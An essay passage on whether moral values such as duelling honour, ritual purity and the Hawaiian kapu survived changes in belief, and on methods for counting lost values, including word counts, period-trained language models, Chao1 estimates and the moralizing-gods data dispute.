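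In an early pistol duel, Richard Thornhill and Sir Cholmley Deering walked towards each other and fired from less than four yards, and Deering died. In the second half of the eighteenth century, duellists typically stood ten paces apart. In 72 of the 78 duels for which Shoemaker knew the number of shots, each side fired only once or twice. The seconds, the friends who accompanied each man, had once joined in the fighting, but by then they tried to reconcile the two men before the duel and to stop it after the first shots.

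Shoemaker concludes that the purpose of a duel had changed. In the late seventeenth century, a man who accepted a challenge came prepared to kill, and hoped people would think him brave for it. A century later, a duellist mainly had to stand still while someone shot at him. In 1762, for example, Lord Talbot challenged the politician John Wilkes, who had refused to say whether he wrote an article mocking him. Both men fired and missed, and Wilkes immediately admitted he was the author. He could have said so beforehand and avoided the duel, but people might have thought he was afraid.

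How much of honour had survived by 1800 depends on how specifically we define it. Honour had already changed if it required a gentleman to defeat the man who insulted him. But if it required him to risk his life over a serious insult, Wilkes and Talbot met the requirement as fully as any swordsman, though the risk had fallen by about two thirds. The number of duels is poor evidence on either question. Shoemaker suggests that lower death rates may have helped duelling to flourish, since a man could satisfy honour at less risk.

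### How honour turned against the duel

Duelling had always been controversial. Critics from Francis Bacon onwards argued that duellists had a false idea of honour, which came from fashion and the fear of shame, and that true honour was virtue. In Samuel Richardson's novel *Sir Charles Grandison* (1753), the hero refuses to fight and explains that killing a man over a point of honour is dishonourable. Ordinary Londoners often disapproved too. When two Americans met to fight in Hyde Park in 1796, about ten people who had been bathing in the Serpentine ran to stop them, but arrived too late to prevent a death.

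For two centuries these objections had little effect on duellists. Appiah argued in *The Honor Code* (2010) that gentlemen already knew duelling was illegal, unchristian and irrational, and that they gave it up when it stopped bringing them respect. In 1829 the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, fought Lord Winchilsea in a quarrel over Catholic emancipation, and many people found the duel absurd. Duelling also became a weaker sign of being a gentleman as men of lower rank took it up. On this account, people still cared about honour but changed their view of what earned it, so the fear of looking contemptible that had once led men to duel began to deter them.

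The historical details fit this fairly well. When someone challenged Robert Peel to a duel in the 1840s, he refused because he thought it would be childish. But laws and money also mattered. In the same decade, the army revised its rules and the government refused pensions to the widows of officers who died in duels, which gave officers a respectable reason to decline. Shoemaker quotes another historian, Antony Simpson, who thought men took this chance so quickly because many had long disliked duelling in secret. Some regiments were slower to change. As late as 1862, a court martial heard that a colonel had tried to bully a captain out of the regiment for not fighting a duel.

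Appiah explains how the change came about, but his account doesn't show that honour survived in the sense that matters for the argument from history. A gentleman in 1780 would have been ashamed to refuse a challenge, while his grandson in 1860 would usually have been ashamed to send one. People still spoke of honour and felt shame, but about the opposite conduct, which makes this one of the clearest cases of replacement in history.

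### Where honour still governs conduct

Honour has survived better in some societies than it did among English gentlemen. Demetriou describes present-day "cultures of honour", in which men are expected to answer an insult quickly and violently. Examples include the Pashtuns of Pakistan and Afghanistan and several herding peoples in East Africa. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen argued in *Culture of Honor* (1996) that such codes are useful where the state is weak and property is easy to steal, because a herder known for taking revenge is less likely to lose his cattle. Similar codes can develop in cities among people who can't rely on the police.

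Nisbett and Cohen thought that the American South had inherited a code of this kind, and they tested the idea with students at the University of Michigan. A man working for the researchers bumped into some of the students in a corridor and called them "asshole". Cortisol, a stress hormone, rose by 79 per cent in the insulted southerners and by 33 per cent in the insulted northerners, whose rise was no larger than that of students he left alone. In another version, a very large man then walked towards the student along a corridor too narrow for both of them. Southerners who had not been insulted stepped aside when he was about nine feet away, while insulted southerners waited until he was about three feet away. The groups were small and no student had to risk his life, but the experiments measured how people reacted to an insult rather than whether they said they valued honour.

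Honour also survives as a motive for killing. Demetriou cites a United Nations report that relatives kill thousands of women each year because they believe the women's sexual conduct, or even their rape, has dishonoured the family. Until 1981, Italian law set a reduced sentence of three to seven years for a man who killed his wife, daughter or sister on discovering her in an illicit affair, if he acted in anger at the offence to his honour. Italians who wanted that law repealed would not have welcomed honour's survival, although people who cite the durability of human values usually have kinder examples in mind.

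### Did science have anything to do with it?

Tocqueville explained honour by social ranks. He thought each nation or class with its own way of life develops special rules about what deserves praise. A medieval nobility held its power by force, so it ranked courage above almost everything and couldn't let a blow go unanswered. He expected these special rules to fade as ranks became more equal, and people to judge one another increasingly by the simple ideas of right and wrong that everyone shares. He thought honour would disappear too if all differences between peoples disappeared.

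Tocqueville didn't expect honour to disappear soon. Americans had their own form of it, which favoured the virtues of a trading people. They admired the courage to cross an ocean quickly or to start again after losing a fortune, and they had little respect for military glory. He had met rich young Americans who took up a profession because public opinion wouldn't let them be idle. In Europe he had known poor aristocrats who stayed idle because working would have lost them the esteem of their equals. Tocqueville attributed both rules to honour, so the word and the social pressure had continued while the conduct they required had changed.

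Tocqueville's forecast was only partly right. The French abolished the legal privileges of the nobility in 1789, but Nye shows in *Honor and Shame* that duelling then spread to the middle class and increased in the 1870s and 1880s, under a republic. Weaker barriers between ranks let ambitious men claim a gentleman's honour for the first time, and many did. Tocqueville might have answered that France was still in transition. He had described the confusion of a country whose classes had come together without yet mixing, but he also predicted that it would be brief. The herders are another difficulty, because they show that men of roughly equal standing can have a very strict code of honour when they lack an effective police force.

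None of these explanations involves a scientific discovery. Honour did once have a supernatural justification. In medieval judicial combat, two noblemen fought with the king's permission, and people supposed that God would give victory to the one who was in the right. A French king last authorised such a combat in 1547. According to Pitt-Rivers, the number of duels in France increased from about that time, so fighting over honour did not depend on the belief that God decided the outcome. Facing the danger was enough to prove a nobleman's honour.

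Honour was therefore lost, at least in the form that English gentlemen knew, but it doesn't belong on a list of values that a scientific revolution destroyed. Including it would be the same kind of mistake as counting parental love as a survivor of Copernicus, and would make survival look rarer than it was.

### Dirt and danger

Ritual purity seems more likely to depend on an ontology, because it often involves an invisible contamination that spreads by contact. The contamination does not always fall on the person to blame. Pitt-Rivers mentions that the Nuer, a people of East Africa, believed adultery created a state of pollution that was likely to make the wronged husband ill, not the adulterer. People in England similarly feared a suicide's corpse, because burying it in the wrong place seemed to endanger people who had done nothing wrong.

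In *Purity and Danger* (1966), the British anthropologist Mary Douglas argued that beliefs about purity and pollution follow from the way people classify the world. She started from the old saying that dirt is matter out of place. Shoes aren't dirty in themselves, but it is dirty to put them on the dining table. Something is dirt only in relation to an order it disturbs, so a culture's ideas about pollution show what order its members are trying to maintain.

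Her most famous example was the list of forbidden animals in Leviticus. The Israelites could eat animals that have cloven hooves and chew the cud, like cattle and sheep. Pigs have cloven hooves but don't chew the cud, so Douglas thought they were unclean because they fit the category badly. Shellfish live in water but lack the fins and scales of a proper fish. In her reading, people honoured the order God had given to creation by avoiding such creatures. She later decided she had been wrong about parts of this and proposed in *Leviticus as Literature* (1999) that some of the rules protected the animals. Her general point, that a rule about pollution can express an idea of order, doesn't depend on this example.

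If she was right, any discovery that changes how people classify things could weaken purity rules. A person who learns from a biologist that whales are mammals and that pigs are ordinary even-toed ungulates loses one possible reason for thinking that some animals don't fit. But zoology has seldom led people to stop keeping the rules. Many observant Jews say they avoid pork because God commanded it, and that reason doesn't depend on how pigs are classified.

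### Was it really about germs?

Many people have defended old purity rules as early hygiene. The philosopher and physician Maimonides argued in the twelfth century that the foods forbidden by Jewish law were unwholesome. The argument became more persuasive in 1860, when the German pathologist Friedrich Zenker showed that people could catch a dangerous worm, *Trichinella*, from infected pork. Moses's ban on pork then seemed to have been a public health measure.

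Neither Reform nor Orthodox Jews behaved as though the ban on pork was meant to prevent disease, although replacing pollution with bacteria and worms looks like a successful reinterpretation. If pork has passed inspection and been cooked thoroughly, the hygienic account gives no reason to avoid it, but on the religious account it is still forbidden. In 1885, Reform rabbis meeting in Pittsburgh declared that the laws on diet and priestly purity came from ideas foreign to the modern mind, and many of their congregants ate pork. Orthodox Jews kept the rule. Douglas thought it was a pity to treat Moses as an enlightened public health official instead of a spiritual leader, even if some of his rules happened to be healthy.

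The German sociologist Norbert Elias found a similar pattern in table manners. For *The Civilizing Process* (1939), he compared European books of etiquette from the Middle Ages onwards. Medieval writers told diners not to spit on the table, and in 1530 Erasmus advised people to turn away when they spat, to avoid hitting anyone. Later writers told people to use a handkerchief, and eventually polite people stopped spitting in company. The early writers justified these rules as a way to show respect for others, especially people of higher rank, and to spare them disgusting sights. Warnings about disease became common only later, when people already felt this way about spitting. Elias concluded that knowledge about infection had not caused the change, though it later gave people a reason to approve of the new manners.

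An experiment from the 1980s suggests that such feelings can persist even when the reason people give for them no longer applies. The psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues dipped a dead, sterilised cockroach into a glass of juice. People who knew that it was sterile still didn't want to drink the juice, though most would probably have said beforehand that they avoided cockroaches because of germs.

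Elias's evidence casts doubt on the hygienic explanation of purity customs. People who now give a medical reason for a custom may have inherited it from people who had no such reason, so medicine may not explain why it survived. Nor can a historian who finds a medical reason in a recent book assume that the custom always had that purpose.

Sometimes the official reason for a ritual changed on a known date. The English Prayer Book of 1549 called its service for women who had recently given birth the purification of women. The 1552 edition called it a thanksgiving, because Protestant clergymen no longer wanted to suggest that childbirth made a woman unclean. Mothers kept going through the ceremony, known as churching, and in the 1950s the sociologists Michael Young and Peter Willmott found that most of the mothers they interviewed in the East End of London still did. Some families thought it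 unlucky to let a new mother visit before she had been churched, so something close to the old belief survived four centuries after the Church had reinterpreted the rite. Today few English mothers have heard of churching, and the obligation counts as abandoned.

### The end of the Hawaiian kapu

In Hawaii, a system of purity rules ended within weeks. The word *kapu*, related to the English "taboo", applied to things that were sacred or forbidden. Men and women had to eat separately, and women could not eat pork, coconuts or most kinds of banana. Breaking these rules could bring a death sentence. King Kamehameha I, who had united the islands, died in May 1819. That November his son Liholiho (Kamehameha II) ate with the women of the court at a feast. When no god punished him, he ordered people to destroy the temples and their images. The high priest supported him. The first Christian missionaries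 did not arrive until the following spring.

Alasdair MacIntyre used this story in *After Virtue* to illustrate his view that modern moral words are fragments of a lost system. Captain Cook's sailors were surprised that Polynesians, whose sexual customs seemed relaxed to them, strictly forbade men and women to eat together. When they asked why, they were told only that it was taboo. MacIntyre inferred that the islanders no longer knew the reason. In his view, the rules had once belonged to a set of beliefs that made sense of them, and they looked arbitrary after those beliefs faded, which was why the king could abolish them so easily. MacIntyre suggested that Nietzsche had tried to do the same to European morality.

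His inference rests on weak evidence. Sailors who barely spoke the language could not easily have learned a theology, and people who gave a stranger a short answer may have known more. The anthropologist Valerio Valeri, in *Kingship and Sacrifice* (1985), reconstructed an elaborate system in which the foods forbidden to women were connected with male gods. The abolition also provoked a rebellion. The king's cousin Kekuaokalani, whom Kamehameha had made guardian of the war god, led it in defence of the old religion and died in battle that December with many of his followers.

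Other explanations don't require the Hawaiians to have forgotten anything. For forty years they had watched foreigners break the kapu without harm, and some Hawaiian women had eaten forbidden food aboard foreign ships. New diseases had killed a large part of the population despite the priests' rituals. The old king's widow Kaahumanu, who pressed Liholiho to eat with the women, also had a political motive. The rules kept even powerful women out of the temples where chiefs made important decisions. Hawaiians customarily suspended the kapu when a king died, and his successor normally restored it, but the people with the most influence over the new king didn't want him to.

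The Hawaiian rule that men and women must eat apart was clearly vulnerable to evidence, because it depended on gods who punished offenders, and it was soon abandoned. That makes it a better example of a failed value than duelling, though the evidence against the gods came from sailors and epidemics, not from scientists. The word for such rules, "kapu", still appears on gates and fences in Hawaii, where it means "keep out".

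### Is purity still a moral concern?

Psychologists disagree about whether purity is a separate part of morality. Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues think it is. Their moral foundations theory holds that people are born ready to learn several kinds of moral concern, including care, loyalty, authority and purity. Purity probably began as disgust, which protected our ancestors from disease, and cultures then attached it to things such as sex, food and sacred objects.

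In a 1993 study of actions that seem offensive but harmless, Haidt and two colleagues told people in Brazil and the United States about a family that cooks and eats its pet dog after a car has killed it. University students in Philadelphia mostly thought the meal was disgusting but not morally wrong. Poorer participants in both countries were much more likely to condemn it. Liane Young and Rebecca Saxe (2011) found that people largely excuse someone who poisons a friend by accident, but are less forgiving of someone who unknowingly commits incest. The reaction to incest resembles the older idea of pollution, in which the contamination is real whatever anyone intended.

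Kurt Gray and his colleagues think all moral judgements are about harm. In their view, people who condemn an impure act believe it hurts someone, though the victim may be a soul, a child who might hear about it, or society in general. Gray and Jonathan Keeney argued in 2015 that the stories used to study purity were less serious and much stranger than those about harm, so researchers may have been measuring reactions to weirdness. In a 2023 review, *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, Gray and three co-authors found about nine meanings of "purity" in the research, from obeying God to not eating disgusting things. They concluded that psychologists had been using the word for whatever seemed wrong without obviously hurting another person.

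Gray's critics also have recent evidence. Mohammad Atari, Haidt and others (2023) tested a new questionnaire in 25 populations and found that answers about purity formed a separate group from answers about care. In the same year, Frederic Hopp and colleagues scanned the brains of 64 people as they judged short stories. All the moral stories activated regions that people use to think about other minds, which fits Gray's view, but a computer could also distinguish the purity stories from the others by the patterns of brain activity they produced. That difference doesn't settle the matter, since stories about incest and stories about theft would probably produce different patterns even if people condemned both as harmful. Gray and Samuel Pratt (2025), in a review of research on morality across cultures, still maintain that purity rests on perceived harm, and that people disagree mainly about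 who or what is vulnerable.

The dispute affects how we should count values. If Haidt is right, purity survives almost everywhere, and a secular person horrified by someone cleaning a toilet with a national flag shares a moral concern with the priests who wrote Leviticus. But that concern would then be an inborn readiness that never rested on any theory about gods or animals, so it would belong with the untouched values. The particular rules people built on it would still need separate entries, and many of those rules have disappeared.

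If Gray is right, purity was a collection of rules, each based on a belief about what causes harm, rather than a single value that could survive or be abandoned. In the 1980s, for example, Richard Shweder and his colleagues interviewed people in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar who thought it seriously wrong for a widow to eat fish. They believed that fish was a "hot" food that might arouse her sexually, and that she would then offend her husband's spirit. On Gray's view, these people wanted to protect the husband. If their grandchildren stop believing that his spirit exists, they should stop objecting to the fish, and the rule will count as an exposed value that was abandoned. On Haidt's view, some of them may still feel that the meal is wrong and look for a new reason, perhaps a medical one.

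## How should failed reinterpretations be counted?

Whether the widow's fish counts as a lost value shouldn't depend on which psychologist the person counting agrees with. Medical researchers publish a trial's design before they treat any patients, so that they can't adjust the rules to suit the results. A historian could likewise fix the rules for counting values before looking up what happened to any of them.

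### Drawing up the list

The list of values should come from sources written before the change of ontology, because their writers didn't know which values would later disappear and so couldn't have left them out for that reason. Four kinds of source are especially useful. Law codes show what rulers punished. Catechisms, which set out religious teaching as questions and answers, show what the clergy wanted everyone to learn. Penitentials, which were handbooks for priests who heard confessions, list a penance for each sin, often in days of fasting, and the penance indicates how serious the sin was. Conduct books contain rules for how to behave at table, in church and towards superiors.

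Relying on one kind of source would bias the count. Catechisms contain many duties to God, so a list made only from them would probably make losses look common. Law codes deal largely with theft, violence and property, which people would want to control under almost any ontology. A researcher could reduce the bias by drawing a fixed number of entries at random from each kind of source, since anyone choosing by hand is likely to pick the strangest.

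The next step is to decide what counts as one item and how detailed the list should be. A workable unit is one requirement that applied to one group in one society. For example, the English Prayer Book of 1549 required clergymen to warn parents not to delay a baptism beyond the first Sunday or holy day after the birth without good reason. The neighbours would have known whether a couple had complied. The whole list should use the same level of detail, so that the duties of parents are described as fully as the duties of duellists.

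Someone who doesn't know the outcomes should then mark which values were exposed, using the reasons people gave at the time. The duty of prompt baptism was exposed, because many parents feared for the soul of a child who died without it. Other cases are mixed. People might have learned from a catechism that theft is wrong because God forbids it, but they also disliked being robbed. Nucci and Turiel asked Amish children whether an act would be permissible if the belief behind the rule were false, and the researcher can ask whether people in the past would have thought so. Old sources seldom contain a direct answer, so some entries will have to count as partly exposed.

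### Coding what happened

Coders next decide whether each value was untouched, reinterpreted, replaced or abandoned, and they should use evidence of conduct wherever it exists. Some parish registers give the dates of both birth and baptism, so a coder can see how long parents waited to baptize a child without guessing what they believed.

At least two coders should judge each value independently, without knowing the hypothesis or which values are marked as exposed. Otherwise a coder who expects values tied to the soul to fail may read an ambiguous diary as evidence of failure. Coders can't be kept completely ignorant, since anyone able to interpret a sixteenth-century prayer book knows about the Reformation and may guess the project's purpose. Including many values that no discovery affected would make that purpose harder to guess.

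The researcher should report how often the coders agreed, and where they didn't. If they mostly disagreed about whether values were reinterpreted or replaced, only the strict survival rate is unreliable, because the lenient rate counts both outcomes as survival.

Coders also need two labels for values they can't assign to an outcome. "Undecided" is for values with plenty of evidence, but people interpret it differently, as they do when asking whether French and German insult laws preserve aristocratic honour. "Unknown" is for values whose later history left too little evidence. Assigning these values to one of the four outcomes anyway would hide how much of the final rate depends on guesswork.

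### Values that fell together

A list of 40 lost values may contain much less evidence than it seems to. Belief in purgatory, for example, gave people a reason to pay for masses for the dead, obtain indulgences and leave money for prayers. When English Protestants rejected purgatory, all three practices lost their purpose, so counting them as three separate failures would overstate the evidence.

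*Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, by Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues (2026), gives some evidence that this is common. They estimated how strongly American writers associated thousands of concepts with morality in each decade from the 1850s to the 2000s. Concepts of the same kind, such as family relationships, tended to gain or lose moral associations together. A computer could identify a concept's category from its moral scores alone 46.7 per cent of the time. Always guessing the most common category would have been right 9.1 per cent of the time.

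Statisticians allow for such clusters by reducing the number of cases they treat as independent:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of values, *m* is the number in each cluster, and *ρ* measures how similar the outcomes within a cluster are. A *ρ* of 0 means they are no more alike than outcomes in different clusters, and a *ρ* of 1 means they are identical. Forty values in five clusters of eight, with a *ρ* of 0.5, give 40/4.5, or about nine. The survival rate stays the same, but the researcher should be about as uncertain of it as if there had been only nine independent values.

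Societies can also change together, because they copy and conquer each other. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it in the 1880s. When the Vatican decided to allow cremation in 1963, the rule changed for Catholics in dozens of countries, and a researcher who counted each country separately would count one decision dozens of times. The simplest remedy is to count a change once, where it began, and record the other countries as having received it.

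### Was a change of ontology responsible?

A value can disappear after a scientific revolution for reasons unrelated to science. Four kinds of evidence help establish the cause.

The first test is whether people gave up the value after the new belief reached them, which may be long after its publication. The ban on usury fails this test, because Parliament first allowed interest just two years after Copernicus's book appeared, when hardly anyone in England could have absorbed it.

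The reasons people gave as they abandoned the value deserve some weight, but they can mislead. As Elias's work on table manners shows, people may adopt a scientific justification for something they had already started doing.

If a discovery undermined a value, people who accepted the discovery should have given up the value sooner than neighbours who rejected it. This comparison works best between people of similar wealth and education, because the first readers of a new scientific book usually differed from their neighbours in other ways.

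Finally, the researcher can compare places the science had reached with places it hadn't. Suppose the share of households keeping a fast falls from 80 to 40 per cent in towns where people have learned the new astronomy, and from 80 to 55 per cent in similar towns where they haven't. Other causes presumably account for 25 points of the fall in both groups, and astronomy for the remaining 15 in the first. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate, which is doubtful if the first also had more printers and merchants.

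The evidence on why English juries came to blame suicides less is mixed. Insanity verdicts became common as educated people stopped blaming the devil for suicide, so the timing is consistent with the change in belief being a cause. But many jurors acted to protect a neighbour's family, and the governing classes gave up the belief without leading the change in verdicts. Juries also stayed severe in one district where local lords guarded their right to suicides' goods, which suggests that money mattered more than belief. A fair coder would record the change in belief as a contributing cause.

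The Hawaiian kapu, or rule, against men and women eating together is a better example. It ended in 1819, after people had seen foreigners break the kapu unharmed. Some women who ate on foreign ships had stopped obeying it before the king did. Political ambition also played a part, but there were presumably ambitious relatives at earlier successions too, and the new king normally restored the kapu then. The difference in 1819 may well have been that people no longer believed the gods would punish them.

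In both cases, even if the loss came from a change of ontology, science may not have caused that change. Politics caused much of it in England, and contact with visiting ships caused it in Hawaii. A count meant to test the effect of scientific revolutions needs a separate column for what caused each change of ontology.

### Counting moral words

Nobody seems to have carried out the whole procedure. Researchers have instead measured moral language in large collections of digitised books, which is much quicker than reading parish registers.

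Kesebir and Kesebir (2012), in *The cultural salience of moral character and virtue declined*, counted moral words in twentieth-century American books. They expected these words to become rarer as the country became more individualistic. General terms such as "virtue", "decency" and "conscience" did become rarer, as did 74 per cent of 50 words for particular virtues, such as "honesty", "patience" and "compassion".

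Michael Prinzing reanalysed the same 50 words over a longer period, from 1800 to 2022, and reached a different conclusion. Use of the words fell sharply in the nineteenth century, showed no significant overall change in the twentieth, and rose in the twenty-first about as fast as it had fallen. The two results can both be right, because Kesebir and Kesebir tested each word separately, while Prinzing modelled the average frequency of all 50. That average depends far more on a common word like "love" than on a rare one like "humbleness", so most of the words could decline without lowering it. The starting date also matters, as it did for the suicide verdicts, because a study that begins in 1901 misses nearly all of the long decline.

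In *Twentieth century morality*, Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam (2019) tracked a broader list of 304 moral terms through English-language books from 1900 to 2007. They gave each term a score of 100 in the year it was most frequent and expressed every other year as a percentage of that peak, so rare and common words counted equally. They then averaged the scores within six sets of words, one for morality in general and five for the concerns in moral foundations theory.

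| Set of words | Trend from 1900 to 2007 |
|---|---|
| General morality | Fell steeply until about 1980, then rose sharply |
| Purity | Fell steeply until about 1980, then rose sharply |
| Loyalty to a group | Rose throughout |
| Authority | Fell until about 1950, peaked in the late 1960s, then fell |
| Harm and care | Fell gently until about 1960, then rose steeply from about 1980 |
| Fairness | Roughly flat, but the measure was unreliable |

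The fairness words weren't a consistent measure. When Wheeler and colleagues split them at random into two halves, the halves tended to move in opposite directions (a correlation of −0.82). They also warned that published books don't necessarily reflect what the public thinks, that the collection may include more scientific writing in later years, and that the mix of British and American books may have changed.

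Even perfect word counts couldn't distinguish a replaced value from a reinterpreted one, because the word can stay in use in both cases. For example, the 50 virtue words include "honor". If a book from 1800 uses it to praise a man for accepting a challenge to a duel, and a book from 1900 uses it to praise a man for refusing one, each use adds one to the total. The counts would show no change, even though the conduct being praised had reversed.

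A word can also become common because people are arguing about a value. The peak in authority words in the late 1960s came largely from words for defying authority, such as "disobey", "dissent" and "rebel", so it reflects growing defiance rather than growing obedience. A value that everybody accepts may seldom need mentioning.

Newer methods use word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, so words used in similar ways get similar numbers. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (2020) uses separate embeddings for each decade from 1800 to 2000 to estimate whether writers treated a concept as a moral matter, whether they approved of it, and which moral concern it involved. Its examples include slavery and democracy, and it found a growing association between democracy and fairness.

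Ramezani and colleagues combined a similar method with records of what people today think of when they see a word. "Smoking", for example, makes many people think of "unhealthy", "addiction" and "bad". They used about 400 million words of American English to estimate what share of each concept's associations were moral words, and how many of those were favourable. Between the 1850s and the 2000s, diseases gained moral associations, while supernatural beings, a category that includes "god", "devil", "ghost" and "alien", lost them.

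The decline for supernatural beings fits with a weakening of the values tied to them. But it could also mean that people kept the same values and justified them in secular terms, or that authors wrote more ghost stories and fewer sermons. Ramezani and colleagues say their method is mainly descriptive and cannot establish causes. Their estimates correlated at about 0.67 with the associations of living people, but nobody can give the same test to people from the 1850s.

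These methods would come closer to the conduct test if researchers tracked practices instead of the names of values. The word "honour" could keep its favourable associations for centuries, while those of "duel" changed from admirable to absurd. A researcher who compared the two words might detect the replacement, but only in what writers approved of, not in what their readers did.

### Language models with a cutoff date

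Another approach is to train a language model only on old texts and ask it questions. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built one from about 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of pre-1913 writing. They also compiled 2,344 historical events to test the model's historical knowledge and check whether information from after the cutoff had leaked in.

A larger model, talkie-1930, was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, its developers then taught it to follow instructions using old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias. They also released a modern model of the same design for comparison.

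In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) gave the model talkie-1930 unfinished sentences to complete with a moral verdict and a reason for it. One was about a wife who goes out to work although her husband earns enough for both of them. If researchers had a series of models with different cutoffs, they could use this method to look for replaced values. A verdict that stayed the same while the reason changed would suggest that people had reinterpreted a value, whereas a changed verdict would suggest that they had replaced or abandoned it.

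Yakura and colleagues instead tested whether talking to such a model would change people's view of the past. They randomly assigned 240 people in Britain and the United States to either talkie-1930 or a modern model. Participants predicted the model's answers and chatted with it. Before the experiment, both groups thought that people a century ago had cared more about being kind and honest than people do today. Participants who used talkie-1930 lowered their average rating of people a century ago from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale, while those who used the modern model lowered it only from 5.54 to 5.39.

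The participants weren't necessarily better informed afterwards. Those who talked to the older model often asked about the subjects on which past and present differ most, such as the treatment of women and racial minorities, and then gave lower ratings for kindness and honesty in general. Yakura and colleagues caution that the model extends what people wrote and preserved, and can't show what people in 1930 believed.

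*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well several such models represent the past, using 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. It also suggests an experiment in which a researcher takes statements of advice from a 1910 conduct book and has a model calculate how probable each would be in other years, countries and kinds of book. A rule of etiquette that was probable in 1850 and improbable in 1920 would be a candidate for the list of losses.

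They concluded that no model they tested was accurate enough for this yet. The basic version of talkie-1930 did best at assigning high probabilities to authentic text. But when questions called for a passage that fit a particular writer and date, it selected the authentic answer only 24.9 per cent of the time. Modern commercial models were much better at writing their own answers. The best scored 71.7 on these questions, compared with an average of 90 for real passages from the period.

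The modern models tended to exaggerate whatever separates old writing from present-day norms, adding "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have used them and making female characters too pious. Their descriptions of what Victorians valued might therefore include too many values that have since disappeared. Better models may overcome this, but they would still learn mostly from people who got into print. Cutoffs of 1913 and 1930 also come long after Copernicus and Darwin, so the two models with those cutoffs can't show what people valued before either of them.

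### Estimating what nobody recorded

Ecologists often have to estimate how many species live in a forest when they have seen only some of them. One method, called Chao1 after the statistician Anne Chao, uses the number of species that turned up exactly once and exactly twice. If many species appeared only once, the observers have probably missed many others. If almost everything appeared several times, they have probably found most of what is there. The formula is:

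estimated total = *S* + (1 − 1/*n*) × *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

*S* is the number of species seen, *n* is the total number of sightings, and *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the numbers of species seen once and twice.

In *Forgotten Books* (2022), Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues applied this to medieval stories of knights and heroes. They treated each story as a species and each surviving manuscript as a sighting. They counted 69 English stories in 176 manuscripts, with 42 stories in only one manuscript and 8 in exactly two. The formula gives an estimate of 42²/(2 × 8), or about 110, lost stories. Adding the 69 known ones gives about 179, so roughly 39 per cent have survived.

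| Language | Stories known | In one manuscript | In two manuscripts | Estimated share of stories surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 69 | 42 | 8 | 38.6% |
| Dutch | 75 | 45 | 13 | 49.2% |
| French | 222 | 90 | 21 | 53.5% |
| Icelandic | 117 | 44 | 28 | 77.3% |
| German | 128 | 36 | 19 | 79.0% |
| Irish | 188 | 69 | 54 | 81.0% |
| All six | 799 | 326 | 143 | 68.3% |

A similar calculation suggested that only 9 per cent of the manuscripts survive, close to the 7 per cent that historians had estimated from medieval library catalogues. A larger share of the stories survives because one copy is enough to preserve a story. Copies were spread more evenly among the Irish and Icelandic stories, which probably protected them. Many French stories had very few copies, so a fire or a bookbinder's knife could more easily destroy the last one.

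A historian of values could treat each duty as a species and each catechism or conduct book that mentions it as a sighting. Suppose the sources contain 60 duties, of which 20 appear in only one book and 10 in exactly two. Without the small correction for *n*, the formula gives an estimate of at least 20²/(2 × 10) = 20 missing duties. The estimate would be a useful warning that the list is incomplete, but several of the method's assumptions are hard to satisfy.

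Chao1 assumes that sightings are independent, but catechism writers copied one another. If a second book copies five duties that had appeared in only one, 15 duties now appear in exactly one book and 15 in exactly two. The estimate of missing duties drops from 20 to 7.5, although the copying adds no new information about what people valued.

The method also assumes that observers can tell which species they are looking at. They can usually tell when two manuscripts contain the same romance, but it is less clear whether a Lenten fast and a Friday fast are one duty or two. Splitting duties more finely tends to create more that appear only once, which raises the estimated number of unseen values. How finely duties are split therefore affects this estimate as well as the survival rate.

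Some values had no chance of appearing in these books. Kestemont and colleagues similarly had to leave out stories that people told aloud and never wrote down. Chao1 allows for some species being much harder to spot than others, but in general it gives only a minimum for the number missing. We can't use it to count any duties labourers had to one another that no clergyman heard of.

The biggest difference between stories and values is what counts as lost. A medieval story is lost when no known manuscript contains it, so an estimate of the missing stories is also an estimate of the losses. But people can live by a value that no book records, and a value that appears in hundreds of penitentials may no longer guide anyone. Chao1 could help estimate how many values the list has missed, but it can't show what happened to them, and it would be risky to assume that they fared like the recorded ones.

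### When "unknown" became "absent"

A dispute about the history of religion shows how much a study's conclusion can depend on blank entries in its data. In 2019, Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues published a study in *Nature* about moralizing gods, which punish people for wronging each other. One theory holds that belief in such gods helped large societies develop, because people who feared divine punishment could trust strangers more easily. LSE's *A fresh look at the origins of moralising religions* reports that the researchers used records of 414 societies in 30 regions over 10,000 years. They concluded that moralizing gods appeared only after societies had grown to about a million people.

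Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, examined the data and the code. Of the 801 observations in the statistical tests, 490, or 61 per cent, had originally been blank because nobody knew whether the society believed in moralizing gods. The code treated every blank as evidence that the society did not believe in them. In the 12 regions that mattered most to the analysis, the database contained only one case in which researchers knew that such gods had been absent before they first appeared.

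Most of the blanks came from smaller societies without writing. Hawaii's moralizing gods, for example, first appear in the data when Europeans arrived to write about them, although historical reconstructions suggest that Hawaiians believed in such gods well before then. When Beheim and colleagues left out the blanks, or filled them in with standard statistical methods, the result reversed, and moralizing gods came before the growth in social complexity.

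The original result was also sensitive to dates. Whitehouse and colleagues had found that societies grew more complex faster in the seven centuries before moralizing gods appeared than in the seven centuries after. Moving each first appearance one century earlier, the smallest unit in the data, reversed this finding.

The spread of beliefs between societies was a further problem. In six of the 12 regions, the first record of moralizing gods coincided with the arrival of conquerors or missionaries. The dataset recorded the conqueror's characteristics for the conquered region, so the population of the Deccan in India appeared to jump from a few thousand to many millions within a century. When Beheim and colleagues excluded these six regions, the difference in growth before and after the first record of these gods was no longer statistically significant.

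Whitehouse and colleagues retracted the article but didn't abandon its conclusion. In *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, they presented a corrected analysis with an expanded database and reported that fixing the treatment of missing data had not significantly changed their main findings. The order in which gods and large societies appeared remains in dispute, but it is much clearer that the original analysis couldn't establish it, because the result depended on what the researchers assumed about the missing data.

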